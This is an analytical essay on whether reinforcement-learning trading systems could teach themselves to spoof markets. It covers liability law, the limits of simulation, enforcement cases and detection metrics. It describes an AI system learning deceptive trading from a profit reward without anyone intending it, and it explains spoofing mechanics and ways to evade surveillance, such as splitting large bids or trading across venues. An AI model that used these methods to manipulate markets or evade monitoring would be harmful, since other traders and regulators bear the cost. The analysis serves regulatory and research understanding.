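The relevant knowledge may also be scattered among employees. One might know that the system can post large bids while selling, a second might see the cancellation rate, and a third might notice that sales go unusually well. American courts disagree on whether a regulator may combine these pieces and treat them as the company's knowledge. The CFTC declined to rule this out, partly because the theory encourages companies to share information internally. But combining three innocent pieces of knowledge doesn't establish an intent to cancel, so the theory is more useful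 under Rule 180.1 than under the spoofing ban.

A charge of failure to supervise avoids most of this. CFTC rules require registered firms to supervise their business diligently, and the regulator can win by showing that the firm's checks were inadequate. The firm collected logs for three months and nobody examined them for manipulation, which would be hard to defend. But the duty applies only to registered firms, and some firms that trade only their own money don't have to register. The exchange may also be able to bring its own charge. Rule 575 of CME, the exchange operator, which Starkweather and Nelken quote, prohibits orders sent with "reckless disregard" for their effect on orderly trading.

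Under MAR, the regulator could argue that the bids gave false signals, and the developers' ignorance would not rebut that argument. The firm would have to show a legitimate reason for bidding for shares it was trying to sell. The regulator could also bring a separate charge under RTS 6, the EU's technical standard on testing, controls and records for firms that trade by algorithm, or under its British counterpart. RTS 6 requires firms to monitor their trading for signs of manipulation, but this firm monitored only profits and positions.

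The position of individuals is less clear. MAR also applies to people who take part in a company's decision to carry out the activity. The manager who approved the system decided that it should trade, but not that it should post false bids, and the article leaves open which decision counts.

### After an alert

Now suppose the exchange sends the firm a list of 40 occasions on which the system cancelled a large bid just after selling. If a manager reads the list and leaves the system running, they know what it does and accept the result. From then on, a charge of recklessness would be strong, and the CFTC could reasonably infer an intent to cancel. The firm could still argue that it knew about the cancellations without wanting them, but that would be much less convincing after another month of profits.

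| Charge | What the regulator must show | Before the alert | If the firm carries on regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban | A person intended to cancel | Should fail if the firm proves its account | Likely to succeed |
| Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness | Weak without earlier warning signs | Strong |
| Older US manipulation offence | Specific intent to manipulate | Should fail | Uncertain |
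| US failure to supervise | Inadequate supervision by a registered firm | Could well succeed | Strong |
| MAR Article 12 | False or misleading signals | Could well succeed | Strong |
| RTS 6 and UK counterpart | Inadequate testing or monitoring | Could well succeed | Strong |

A vaguer alert would have changed less. If the exchange had mentioned only a high cancellation rate, the firm might in good faith have attributed the rate to normal market making. But it would still have had a reason to investigate, and the longer it did nothing, the more its negligence would have resembled recklessness.

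The firm would protect itself best by stopping the system and investigating. In Europe and Britain it would also have to report its suspicions to the regulator. Byrd's experiment suggests that retraining the system with a penalty for spoofing might not be enough. If the firm restarted the system without checking its order sequences, the firm could no longer say it didn't know spoofing was possible.

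### What is left of the liability gap

The worry about a liability gap is that a system could do what a human spoofer does, and harm the same people, without anyone having the state of mind the law requires. The securities lawyer Joseph Hall, quoted by Davis Polk, says that American manipulation law depends on "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". Without such an actor, a case may fail however clearly the orders look like spoofing.

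Liability for recklessness and poor supervision closes much of this gap, because it covers firms that ignored warnings or didn't monitor their systems properly. That probably describes most firms whose systems would spoof for long. The gap is even smaller under MAR, because the regulator can rely on the false signals themselves.

The remaining problem is mostly American and concerns careful firms. Suppose a firm tested its system thoroughly, monitored its orders and stopped it within an hour of the first suspicious sequence. The firm was not reckless and did not supervise the system poorly, but other traders lost money during that hour. Those who think a strategy's origin is irrelevant would say the firm should pay because it took the profit. Others would object to calling it a manipulator when it did everything a regulator could ask. Making the firm return the profit without a finding of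 manipulation would address both concerns, but it would require a rule that doesn't depend on fault.

The charge also affects the size of the penalty. When Rule 180.1 took effect in 2011, the maximum per violation was the greater of $1 million or three times the gain for manipulation, and the greater of $140,000 or three times the gain for most other violations. The fixed amounts have since risen with inflation. Under the 2011 limits, a firm whose system had gained $100,000 faced up to $1 million for manipulation but at most $300,000 for poor supervision. A firm may therefore be held accountable for a learned strategy but face a smaller penalty.

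Spoofing divided between two systems would be harder to deal with. Starkweather and Nelken imagine trading systems that independently discover they can profit by cooperating in a pattern that would look like spoofing if one system did it alone. One firm's system might post and cancel the large bids while another's makes the sales. The second firm would then profit from any false signals the first firm's orders gave. Holding each firm responsible for its own system leaves open who should answer for the combination.

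### Why a learned case might never be recorded as one

Regulators have an easier job because a strategy's origin doesn't matter. A regulator can win a supervision case by showing that the firm's checks were poor, or an Article 12 case by showing that the firm's orders gave false signals. Neither case requires it to examine the reward function, reconstruct the training or prove that nobody wanted the result. In its published decision, the regulator might report only that the firm had inadequate controls over an automated trading system. Such a decision could establish that real orders formed a manipulative pattern, but not where the pattern came from.

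Regulators could also record a case of learned spoofing as deliberate, even though nobody intended it. The CFTC and the FCA both infer intent from trading patterns, and a firm may settle rather than reveal how its system works.

Under the narrower American ban, a firm accused of intending to cancel its bids can defend itself by showing that the system learned the pattern and that its staff didn't know. This gives the firm more reason to produce the training records than it has under MAR, where the same evidence may reduce the fine but would not defeat the charge. Although MAR is better at holding firms responsible, it may therefore be worse at revealing whether a system taught itself to manipulate a market.

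Better records would help under either system. The AFM wants firms to keep at least the versions of each model, its retraining history, changes to its objective function and a log of interventions. An investigator could use these to find out when a pattern first appeared and whether anyone had asked for it, even if the legal case didn't depend on the answer.

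## Whether a strategy learned in simulation would work in a real market

Nearly all the evidence that a trading system can teach itself to spoof comes from simulated markets. People who expect the same on real exchanges assume that the simulated results apply there. Someone who thinks deployed systems are too restricted can accept every one of those results and still doubt that assumption, because a real system would need somewhere to learn the tactic, and real traders might not react to false orders as simulated ones do.

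### Why historical replay cannot teach spoofing

In the earlier worked example, a system sells 1,000 shares while it has a false bid in the book. The bid trades 2% of the time, and on average it adds $22 to the sale. In historical replay, no recorded buyer raises a bid in response, so the system never makes the $30 gain. If the replay lets the false bid trade, the system still takes the occasional $400 loss. The bid then loses an average of $8 per attempt, and the system learns to stop posting it.

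In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed that replay has this gap. They inserted long series of market orders into recorded Nasdaq data for five stocks and found no systematic effect on the price of any of them, although the replay was otherwise a perfect copy of the market.

Researchers who use replay for other purposes acknowledge the problem. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) tests an execution algorithm on recorded futures data and names the missing market reaction as its main limitation. It describes the assumption that the market won't react as mild when the algorithm accounts for 4.5% of trading and strained at 6.9%. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) also leaves out other traders' reactions. This omission makes a study of execution costs less accurate, but it would remove the whole profit from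 spoofing, which depends on those reactions.

The "manipulator" that Aldridge, Zheng and colleagues trained for *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* had the same problem. It bought and sold three cryptocurrencies at recorded hourly prices, which its trades could not move, so the researchers gave it an extra reward for changing its position. This encouraged the agent to trade a lot, but it still could not deceive anyone.

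Training on replayed market data can teach a system strategies that fail in a live market. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) warns of "simulator shortcuts", such as trading at a price that nobody could have obtained at the time. But a system that trained only on replayed data, and stopped learning before it went live, would not have learned to spoof unless the data contained someone else's spoofing to copy. To learn spoofing without such examples, it would need a simulator that reacts to its orders, or trial and error in a live market.

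### Training in a simulator that reacts

A firm can build a reactive market by writing rules for the simulated traders, as Byrd did. This takes few resources, but the designer then decides how easy the traders are to fool. A firm can instead train a generative model on exchange messages, so that it produces each new order in response to earlier ones, including the learner's. *TradeFM* (2026) proposes using such a model for reinforcement learning. In its tests, inserted sell orders lowered the simulated price and inserted buy orders raised it.

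Nigmatulin and colleagues measured how realistic these reactions are. They let five generative models continue stretches of real Nasdaq data and inserted 100 small market orders into each continuation. They then repeated the runs with the inserted orders hidden from the model, which left only the mechanical effect of removing shares from the book. For all 25 combinations of model and stock, the price moved at least three times as far when the model could see the orders. The simulated traders were therefore reacting, but not realistically. In real markets, the price change caused by a large order is roughly

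*σ* × *Y* × √(*Q*/*V*),

where *σ* is the daily volatility, *Q* the size of the order, *V* the day's volume and *Y* about 0.5. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far. In the simulated markets it would have moved the price between 2.4 and 5.4 times as far. For AMD shares, the effect was also 4 to 17 times too strong. A real price falls back to about two-thirds of its peak soon after the buying stops, but the simulated prices showed no credible sign of doing so.

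A system trained in such a market might learn to push up the price with genuine purchases and then fail on a real exchange, where the price would partly fall back before the system could sell. The implications for spoofing are less clear, because all the inserted orders traded immediately and the benchmark did not test how the models respond to a large bid that someone later cancels.

Computing costs would not deter a large firm. A run of about 40,000 messages on one high-end AI chip took under a minute with three of the models and about 12 minutes with the two that had a longer memory. At those speeds, 2,500 training runs would take less than two days with the faster models and about three weeks with the slower ones. It is not publicly known whether any firm has trained a live trading system this way.

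Simpler models can also use exchange data. García Arenas estimated how often limit orders trade by adding imaginary one-unit orders to the back of recorded queues and checking whether real trades would have reached them. This works well for small, genuine orders, but the market's response to a large false order is still an assumption built into the model.

Some venues' data don't even show where each order stands in the queue. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) had to reconstruct individual orders from the total quantity at each price, and so had to invent their places in the queue. A system trained in such a simulator would not reliably learn how often a false bid gets filled.

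### Live trial and error

A system could instead learn from its own results on an exchange. The firm running it would have to let it try new sequences of orders with real money, because the system can't learn how the market reacts to a false bid without posting one.

The time this takes depends on how clearly the benefit stands out from ordinary price movements. Suppose that the sale price in the worked example varies by 5 cents a share for unrelated reasons, which is a standard deviation of $50 on 1,000 shares. The occasional $400 losses raise this to about $75 for sales made with a false bid. For the $22 benefit to stand out by two standard errors, the system would need about

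(50² + 75²) / 11² ≈ 67

sales of each kind. If the price varied by 20 cents, it would need almost 700. A busy system could make that many sales in days. The harder part is trying the right sequence often enough to begin with, among many others that lose money.

Slower forms of manipulation take longer to learn. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent on 500 simulated rounds of buying and selling. In their model, a trade of *v* shares permanently moves the price in proportion to *v* to the power of 0.1, so small trades move it almost as much as large ones. Twenty equal purchases raise the price nearly 15 times as far as a single sale of all those shares lowers it. The agent learned to buy 20 times and then sell everything at once. Tsaknaki et al. assume that a large order takes 0.39 of a trading day on average.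 At that pace, 500 rounds in a live market would take 195 trading days, or about nine months.

The agent made money at moderate volatility. At a volatility based on Microsoft shares, it made no statistically significant profit in 1,000 tests, and neither did a strategy calculated with full knowledge of the model. That volatility may have been too high. Tsaknaki and colleagues estimated it at 0.0168 for a whole order, but their equations seem to apply it at each of the order's 21 steps. The equivalent volatility per step would be about 0.0037, close to the 0.0030 at which the agent made money.

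The agent also probably did not discover the pattern from profit alone. The reward, as the paper defines it, increases with the value of the shares bought at each step, even though buying costs money. The agent therefore had a reason to buy first, whatever the eventual profit, and with the sign reversed, it sold first.

Banks trade on real exchanges with execution systems trained by reinforcement learning, but those systems don't necessarily experiment freely there. No published live test seems to have checked whether a system that learns by trial and error drifts into manipulation.

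### Copying a human spoofer

A system can learn spoofing from recorded data if someone was spoofing when the data were recorded. The data then include other traders' reactions to the false bids and the better sales that followed. A firm could train a system to imitate profitable traders, or use offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded actions and their results without trying anything new. If 100 of the 100,000 sales in a log were made with the help of a false bid, that would be more than the 67 examples calculated above. But a human spoofer presumably chose good moments, so the system might attribute to the bid gains that came from timing.

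The main difficulty is getting data that show the same trader posted the bid and made the sale, because public market data generally don't identify traders. A study of spoofing on the Korea Exchange, which García Arenas cites, used a proprietary dataset that identified them. A firm has such records for its own staff, so it could train a system on an employee's undetected spoofing without realising it. No firm is known to have done this. It is debatable whether the result would count as learned manipulation, since the employee chose the pattern, though not to teach it to the system.

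### Deep markets and thin ones

Even a system that has learned to spoof may profit little from it in some markets. In 2024, Gu, Wang and colleagues compared nine simulated markets in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*. Each had a spoofer, a market maker, 12 "zero-intelligence" traders who ignored the order book, and 12 traders who used it to estimate which prices were likely to trade. The spoofer placed a false bid for 200 units just below the best price, while every other order was for one unit. The traders who used the order book treated unfilled bids as rejected, so the false bid led them to estimate that lower bids had little chance of trading, and they bid more.

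The spoofer always posted the false bid together with a genuine one-unit ask. Its three strategies differed only in the price of that ask:

- The baseline strategy asked one tick (the smallest price step) above the asset's estimated value.
- The tuned strategy asked a fixed distance above the value, chosen by searching for the most profitable one.
- The learned strategy used reinforcement learning to vary the distance with market conditions, after 2,500 training simulations.

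Because the designers built in the false bid, the experiment shows how well spoofing pays but not whether a learner would discover it.

All three strategies made money on average in all nine markets. The tuned and learned strategies earned much more than the baseline, especially in thin markets. Gu and colleagues show the profits themselves only in a chart, but they give figures for the tuned strategy's best asking price and for how much more it earned by updating its orders about every 50 time steps instead of every 167:

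| Market maker's bid-ask gap (ticks) | Distance between its orders (ticks) | Best ask above value (ticks) | Extra profit from speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 10 | 34.5% |
| 16 | 50 | 40 | 26.5% |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 20.6% |
| 64 | 10 | 40 | 32.7% |
| 64 | 50 | 80 | 21.1% |
| 64 | 100 | 110 | 16.4% |
| 256 | 10 | 100 | 14.2% |
| 256 | 50 | 110 | 18.7% |
| 256 | 100 | 140 | 12.6% |

In the deepest market (the first row), the market maker's many asks close to the asset's value undercut the spoofer and weakened the false bid's effect on traders who read the order book. The spoofer's best strategy there was to sell often for a small gain, much like an ordinary trader. In the thinnest market (the last row), it sold less often and charged far more. A learned spoofer might therefore be less profitable in a deep market but harder to recognise.

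The simulation probably overstates how well liquidity protects a market. Its market maker bases its prices on the asset's underlying value and uses the order book only to keep its orders from trading immediately, so a false bid doesn't change its estimate of that value. Real market makers often use the book to predict prices, so they might raise their asks when the false bid appears.

A thinly traded market offers a spoofer more profit per sale but fewer buyers, and evidence is mixed on which markets human spoofers choose. According to García Arenas, those in the Korean study tended to choose volatile shares in smaller companies, while a study of Taiwanese futures found spoofing where trading was heavy.

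### Obstacles on a real exchange

Competitors in a real market could learn to give less weight to suspicious orders, which Byrd's simulated traders never did. García Arenas accepts that traders may adapt to a manipulative algorithm, which would change the model's probabilities. But if one large bid in 100 is false, a trader who ignores all large bids also ignores 99 genuine ones. García Arenas cites a theoretical model in which spoofing persists even after every trader has adjusted to the others' behaviour. A study of Canadian shares found slower price discovery and higher volatility, as this model predicts, but no strong sign of the wider bid-ask gaps it also predicts.

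Another obstacle is that someone may fill the false bid. García Arenas's Nasdaq data from April 2023 allow a rough estimate of this risk. The table shows how many shares someone would have to add to an average best bid to make it twice the size of the best ask, and how often a new one-unit bid at that price would trade when the book is balanced:

| Stock | Shares to add | Trades within 0.5 seconds | Trades within 5 seconds |
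|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 125 | 10.6% | 57.4% |
| Tesla | 210 | 14.8% | 62.0% |
| Amazon | 610 | 5.7% | 45.7% |
| Apple | 620 | 7.0% | 52.1% |
| Cisco | 2,000 | 0.6% | 10.3% |
| Intel | 3,660 | 0.9% | 13.1% |

Suppose the false bid lets a system sell 100 shares for one cent more each, and the system loses one cent a share if the whole bid trades. By the earlier formula, spoofing pays if the chance of a fill is below 100/125, or 80%, for Microsoft and 100/2,000, or 5%, for Cisco. A system that cancels within half a second would be well below both limits, but one that waits five seconds would exceed the limit for Cisco. Cancelling quickly can therefore keep this risk manageable if the bid raises the price by a cent. That is far from certain for a bid of 125 Microsoft shares on one exchange, since traders can also see the bids on other exchanges.

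Exchanges can also limit or charge for a high ratio of orders to trades, and Aldridge and colleagues suggest fees that rise with this ratio. But ordinary trading also involves many messages per trade. In the data Nigmatulin and colleagues used, only about one message in 43 for AMD, and one in 77 for Google, was a market order. A spoofer needs three messages per attempt: the false bid, the genuine ask and the cancellation. Even if only one attempt in ten led to a sale, the spoofer would send 30 messages per trade, fewer than the average for AMD. A limit on the ratio of shares ordered to shares traded would work better against large false bids. The spoofer in the worked example orders 21 shares for every one it trades, although a firm could lower this ratio with honest trading.

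Pre-trade limits on price and size would be even less likely to stop a false bid for 125 shares than the 20,000-share bid in the worked example. A firm's own surveillance is a more serious obstacle. García Arenas expects learned manipulation to produce simple sequences that are easy to identify within one order book. The sequences are harder to find if the system posts the false order on one exchange and trades on another, or if several market makers take advantage of each other's false orders. Surveillance also doesn't stop a system from learning to spoof unless someone acts on the alerts or lowers the system's reward when it triggers them.

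Many of these obstacles are weaker on lightly policed cryptocurrency venues. Aldridge and colleagues say these venues largely lack protections like circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp price move. Circuit breakers aren't designed to stop spoofing, but a venue without them may also have weak surveillance. Many tokens also trade thinly, and Gu and colleagues' results suggest that a slower spoofer would lose less of its profit in thin markets. But a thin market gives a learner less experience. If a token trades only a few times a day, 67 sales of each kind could take months.

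### Whether false orders fool real algorithms

A spoofing strategy learned in simulation would work in a real market only if real traders react to false orders. The best evidence that they do is that human spoofers have made money. The Korean study found that spoofing brought substantial extra profits, and Gu and colleagues cite the trader Navinder Sarao, who made $40 million. If nobody had reacted, the false orders would have earned nothing and occasionally lost money.

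We can't tell from these profits how much of the money came from algorithms and how much from people, and the known cases may be unusually successful. But the Dutch firms in the AFM's investigation fed the imbalance of the order book directly into their price predictions, so a false bid would change at least one input. Their orders might not change, since some models had hundreds of inputs and may have learned from past data to give short-lived bids little weight. Real algorithms can probably be fooled, but less easily than Byrd's simulated traders.

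### What would settle the question

Regulators could measure directly how prices react to false orders, because they can obtain order records that identify the traders, and successful prosecutions establish which orders were false. They could compare price movements after those orders with those after honest orders of the same size, placed when the order book looked similar. If prices reacted much less to the false orders, simulations that treat the two alike would exaggerate the profits from spoofing. Researchers could then insert the same false orders into generative market models and check whether the simulated prices react as the real ones did.

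The most direct test would be to connect a learning system to a closed exchange where trading firms run the algorithms they use in live markets. The system would be rewarded only for profit and could place and cancel orders on both sides of the book. The firms' algorithms would react as they normally do, and no outside investor would lose money. If the system learned to spoof in most of many separate training runs, it would be hard to argue that the simulated results apply only to simulations. If it never did, the researchers would need to show that a program written to spoof could make money on the same exchange, because if it couldn't, there would have been no profitable spoofing strategy for the system to learn.

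## Whether the enforcement record holds a case

One documented case from a real exchange would make many of the doubts about simulations irrelevant. Regulators have pursued algorithmic manipulation for more than a decade, and in each of the best-documented cases the evidence shows that a person chose the manipulative pattern. The nearest thing to an exception is an incident that the FCA described in two sentences, without naming the firm.

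### Coscia's decoys

Michael Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and ran them for about ten weeks from August 2011. The federal appeal ruling that upheld his conviction, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Seventh Circuit, 2017), describes one round of trading in copper futures. Coscia offered five contracts at 32755 (in the exchange's price units), slightly above the market price. He then placed large bids at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and the five contracts sold. To buy them back at a lower price, he bid 32750 for five contracts and posted asks for 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. The small bid traded, and he immediately cancelled the large asks. The round took about two-thirds of a second and gained one tick per contract. He repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

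Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for them to act "[l]ike a decoy" and to "pump [the] market". The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as part of a large order or all of the small order traded. The small orders had no similar rules. When the CFTC asked Coscia why, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that it was common sense because it reduced his risk.

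Coscia told the CFTC that he had watched the screen and noticed more trading when one side of the order book was larger than the other. Cartea and colleagues measured much the same pattern on Nasdaq, and their simulated market maker profited from it. A learning system could discover this pattern from its own trading results, but in this case Coscia noticed it himself and paid a programmer to exploit it.

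### Sarao's commissioned software

Navinder Sarao traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from London. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), his program typically posted four to six very large sell orders at once, starting at least three or four price levels above the best ask. When the market moved, the program moved the orders with it, so other traders could see them but were unlikely to fill them.

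Sarao later admitted the complaint's allegations. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) announced a settlement of more than $38 million and noted that he had pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. On 6 May 2010, the day of the "Flash Crash" in American share prices, his program modified its orders over 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded.

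Sarao's emails show how the program came about. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2015) quotes him telling a programmer in early 2009 that when he had bet on a fall he wanted "to spoof it down". He asked for orders that would wait behind everyone else's at the same price and cancel themselves if the market came close. He also wanted to vary their sizes easily, because other traders would otherwise notice, "rendering my spoofing pointless". Early versions worked badly, and he complained repeatedly that other traders were filling his false orders and costing him too much money.

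These losses are the same kind as the $400 losses in the earlier worked example. Sarao responded to them by asking for better software, but a reinforcement learning system could make a similar correction from the losses alone. Its orders might look like his, but there would be no email about wanting to spoof.

Exchanges had asked Sarao about his cancelled orders in 2009 and 2010. He told the German exchange Eurex that he entered and deleted every order by hand and used no program that made his orders less likely to trade. His emails contradicted this. A firm whose system had learned to spoof might give an equally misleading answer in good faith, and its emails would support that answer.

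### Athena's closing trades

Athena Capital Research, a New York high-frequency trading firm, manipulated prices with genuine trades. Nasdaq ends each day with an auction that sets every share's closing price. If more people wanted to sell a share in the auction than to buy it, Athena would place an order to buy in the auction and sell the same share in the ordinary market before the auction took place. Suppose it sold 10,000 shares in the last two seconds at an average of $19.98, pushing the price from $20.00 to $19.96, and then bought 10,000 shares in the auction at $19.96. It would make $200.

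The SEC (2014) found that Athena did this on almost every trading day from June to December 2009, using an algorithm it called Gravy. Its trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq's volume in the affected shares in the seconds before the close. Athena added other algorithms, called Collars, to give its auction orders priority over competitors' orders. It paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings.

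Selling before the auction also had an innocent use. A firm that expects to buy 10,000 shares at the close can sell 10,000 first so that it doesn't hold them overnight. The SEC therefore needed evidence that Athena wanted to move the price. It relied on numerous internal emails, according to White & Case's *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm* (2014). In some, staff called what they were doing "owning the game". After one day's trading failed to affect the price, a manager suggested making sure they always traded in large enough size.

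Athena's scheme would be the easiest of the three to mistake for ordinary trading if a machine had learned it. A system rewarded for selling above the closing price could learn to make large, late sales because they earned the most reward. Surveillance for spoofing would not detect this, because the scheme doesn't depend on cancelled orders, and the firm might have no written record of anyone wanting to influence the close.

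### The algorithm in *Market Watch 67*

The possible exception appeared in the FCA's *Market Watch 67* (2021), a newsletter on market conduct. Under the heading "Addressing potentially poorly designed algorithms", the FCA wrote that its own surveillance had identified trading by an algorithmic firm. It had "potential concerns" about how the algorithms running the firm's various strategies were affecting the market. After the FCA made enquiries, the firm adjusted "the relevant algorithm" and its controls to help avoid "an undue influence on the market".

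The FCA did not name the firm or the security, or say when the trading took place, what the orders looked like or what the firm changed. It also did not mention machine learning. WilmerHale's *The risk of market abuse in algorithmic trading* (2021), a law firm's commentary, remarks on the lack of detail but calls the incident a reminder of the challenges of complex algorithmic trading "and AI systems". Someone who knew of the incident only from the commentary might assume it involved AI.

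The disclosure meets only one of the four conditions for a learned case:

| Condition | What the FCA disclosed |
|---|---|
| Real orders on a real venue | Met: the surveillance uses trading venues' order records |
| A manipulative pattern | Not established: "potential concerns" about the effect on the market |
| Origin in training | No information |
| Nobody chose or wanted the pattern | Not stated, though "poorly designed" suggests an accident |

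The newsletter's next item is about a human trader, and there the FCA did use the word "spoofing". Its concern about the algorithm may therefore have been something else, such as trading too much too quickly. Alternatively, one of the firm's strategies may have posted large bids while another was independently selling. Together, their orders could look like spoofing even though neither strategy was deceptive.

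An ordinary design fault seems the most likely explanation. Reinforcement learning was probably rare in this kind of trading in 2021, since the AFM found none at four large Dutch trading firms the following year. But the FCA's account is also consistent with a learned pattern. The FCA could settle the question by publishing a sentence on how the algorithm came to behave this way.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

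One general web search and one news search for 2025 and 2026 found no case in which a defendant or a regulator blamed a self-learning system. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because the searches did not cover the decisions of the SEC, the CFTC, the FCA, the AFM, Germany's BaFin or Asian regulators, regulator by regulator, or cover crypto or prediction markets separately. They could easily have missed a decision published only in Korean, or one described as a failure of controls.

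The cases that did turn up were about people. In April 2026 the SEC sued Harsh Patel, a day trader. Its *Complaint* (2026) accuses him of making more than $5 million by manipulating over 400 securities. One afternoon in 2021, he allegedly placed 22 orders for AeroCentury shares in 11 minutes and drove the best bid from $7.35 to $8.50, while also posting bids he didn't want anyone to fill. He then allegedly sold all 33,945 of his shares within ten seconds, for a profit of $19,456, and cancelled the remaining bids.

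The SEC cites warnings from Patel's brokers as evidence that he knew what he was doing. One broker explained to him in a recorded call how his orders were manipulating prices. After brokers restricted or closed his accounts, he allegedly kept trading in the names of a relative and a friend.

Two months later, the SEC (2026) announced a settlement with Mingran Wang, whom the US Department of Justice also charged criminally. The SEC alleged that he had posted false orders through one broker and made his real trades through another, in more than 150 thinly traded securities. According to the SEC, he admitted to federal investigators that he had been trying to "walk the price up".

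Bloomberg Law reported in May 2026 that the trader Sidney Lebental had settled allegations of spoofing in US Treasury futures, without admitting or denying them. The main court ruling of the period also involved human traders. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* reports that in August 2025 the court rejected three former JPMorgan traders' argument that their false orders were not fraud.

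Exchanges also bring their own cases. *CME Group Disciplinary Activity Remained Steady in 2025* (2026), a press release in Traders Magazine, reported that CME's notices about disruptive practices, the category that includes spoofing, fell sharply in 2025. The drop could mean that there was less spoofing, that CME detected less of it, or that CME had other priorities.

Even a complete search of these two years of enforcement actions would mostly have covered older trading. The SEC sued Patel 27 months after the trading period in its complaint, and settled with Mingran Wang 19 months after the period in his case. In Athena's case, the delay was nearly five years. If a system learned to spoof in 2026, the public might not hear of it until 2028 or later.

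### Finding spoofing in order data

False orders rarely trade, so a regulator that looked only at trades would miss most of them. Since 2017 the FCA has required the main British share-trading venues to provide their order records, which in 2021 amounted to about 150 million messages a day. The FCA combines the records from all the venues and uses algorithms to search them for known kinds of manipulation, including spoofing and Athena's practice of trading heavily just before the close. Firms and venues also report suspicious orders to the FCA.

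The merged view helps when someone spreads a scheme across several venues, but it depends on accurate codes linking each order to a client. The FCA warned that firms' mistakes in these codes could corrupt the data. A false bid and the sale that profits from it might then appear to come from different traders. In 2021 the FCA systematically collected order records only for shares. For other markets, it relied on firms' and venues' own surveillance and asked for data when needed.

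A high cancellation rate would not have distinguished Coscia, whose lawyers told the court that high-frequency traders in general cancel 98% of their orders. The prosecution's witnesses used measures that set him apart more clearly:

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
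| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size divided by average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

The last measure works because honest cancellations barely affect it. A market maker that posts only ten-contract orders and cancels 98% of them scores 100% if the rest trade in full, because its average order and average trade are both ten contracts. The spoofer in the worked example posts one order for 20,000 shares and one for 1,000, and only the smaller one trades. Its average order is 10,500 shares and its average trade is 1,000, so it scores 1,050%.

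A spoofer could defeat this measure by replacing the large bid with 20 bids for 1,000 shares each, which would bring the score down to 100%. An investigator would then have to compare how often orders on each side of the book traded. None of these measures requires access to the trader's code, so they should work equally well on a system that learned to spoof.

### From a pattern to an intention

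These figures show that Coscia's large orders hardly ever traded, but the prosecution also had to prove that he intended to cancel them when he placed them. The Seventh Circuit noted that no single piece of circumstantial evidence necessarily establishes spoofing. The order data, Park's testimony and the rules in the software were together enough for a jury to infer that intent.

The FCA can draw this inference without messages or witnesses. An honest seller has little reason to place a much larger bid, especially one that disappears whenever the sale goes through. A trader might cancel such a bid once after a change of mind, but each repetition makes coincidence less plausible.

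The FCA's surveillance algorithms found the trading of Corrado Abbattista, the former chief investment officer of a hedge fund, in this kind of data. Between January and May 2017, he repeatedly placed large orders on one side of the book and smaller orders on the other. The FCA concluded that he wanted only the smaller orders to trade. Its summary in *Market Watch 67* cites only the orders, not any messages, and says the large ones far exceeded the typical market size.

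Learning systems make it less reliable to infer intent from a trading pattern. Suppose a market has 100,000 traders, of whom 100 spoof deliberately, and surveillance finds a suspicious pattern in the orders of 90 of the spoofers and, by coincidence, 10 honest traders. An investigator who infers intent from the pattern is right 90% of the time. Now suppose that 20 of the other honest traders are replaced by firms whose systems have learned to spoof, and that the pattern appears in the orders of 18 of these firms. The investigator is now right about intent in only 90 of 118 cases, or 76%, even though the share of cases that involve spoofing has risen slightly, to 108 of 118, or 92%.

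If the investigator accuses all 118, the record will contain 18 learned cases that look like deliberate ones.

### Which cases become public

The best-documented cases rest on evidence that people leave behind when they plan something:

| Case | Evidence of what the person wanted |
|---|---|
| Coscia | Programmer's testimony, cancellation rules, order data |
| Sarao | Emails to programmers, his own admission |
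| Athena | Internal emails |
| Mingran Wang | Admission to investigators, efforts to conceal his trading |
| Patel (alleged) | Brokers' warnings, trading in other people's names |
| Abbattista | Order data, in the FCA's summary |

Learned spoofing would leave little of this evidence unless somebody at the firm discovered the pattern and discussed it. Investigators who choose cases they can prove will therefore tend to choose programmed manipulation, even if both kinds occur.

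A rough calculation shows how strong this selection effect could be. Suppose that 100 firms run programs written to spoof, 10 run systems that learned to spoof, and surveillance flags half of each group. Suppose also that regulators find enough messages or testimony to bring public cases over 60% of the flagged programs, but recognise and publicly describe only 4% of the flagged learning systems as having learned to spoof. On average, the record would then contain 30 programmed cases and 0.2 learned ones. Each learning system would have a 2% chance of appearing in the record as a learned case, so the chance that none appears is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

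These numbers are invented, and some differences between people and machines could make a machine's manipulation easier to detect. Sarao wanted to vary his order sizes and Mingran Wang used two brokers, both to avoid notice. A system rewarded only for profit gains nothing by hiding unless alerts interrupt its trading, so it might spoof openly and often, as the simulated market makers of Cartea and colleagues did.

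American defendants also have a reason to reveal that a system learned to spoof by itself, since this could defeat a charge that depends on intent. None of the defendants above is known to have claimed this. That is somewhat better evidence that it didn't happen than the lack of an announcement from regulators, but many cases settle before the defendant has to explain how the trading came about.

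Regulators also deal with many suspicious patterns privately. The FCA wrote in 2021 that many of its outcomes were not public and that it intended to share more of them. In one case it shared, a bank investigated and dismissed a trader over large orders in European government bond futures that disappeared within seconds. A firm that found the same pattern in a learning system could retrain the system instead of dismissing anyone, and there might be no public record.

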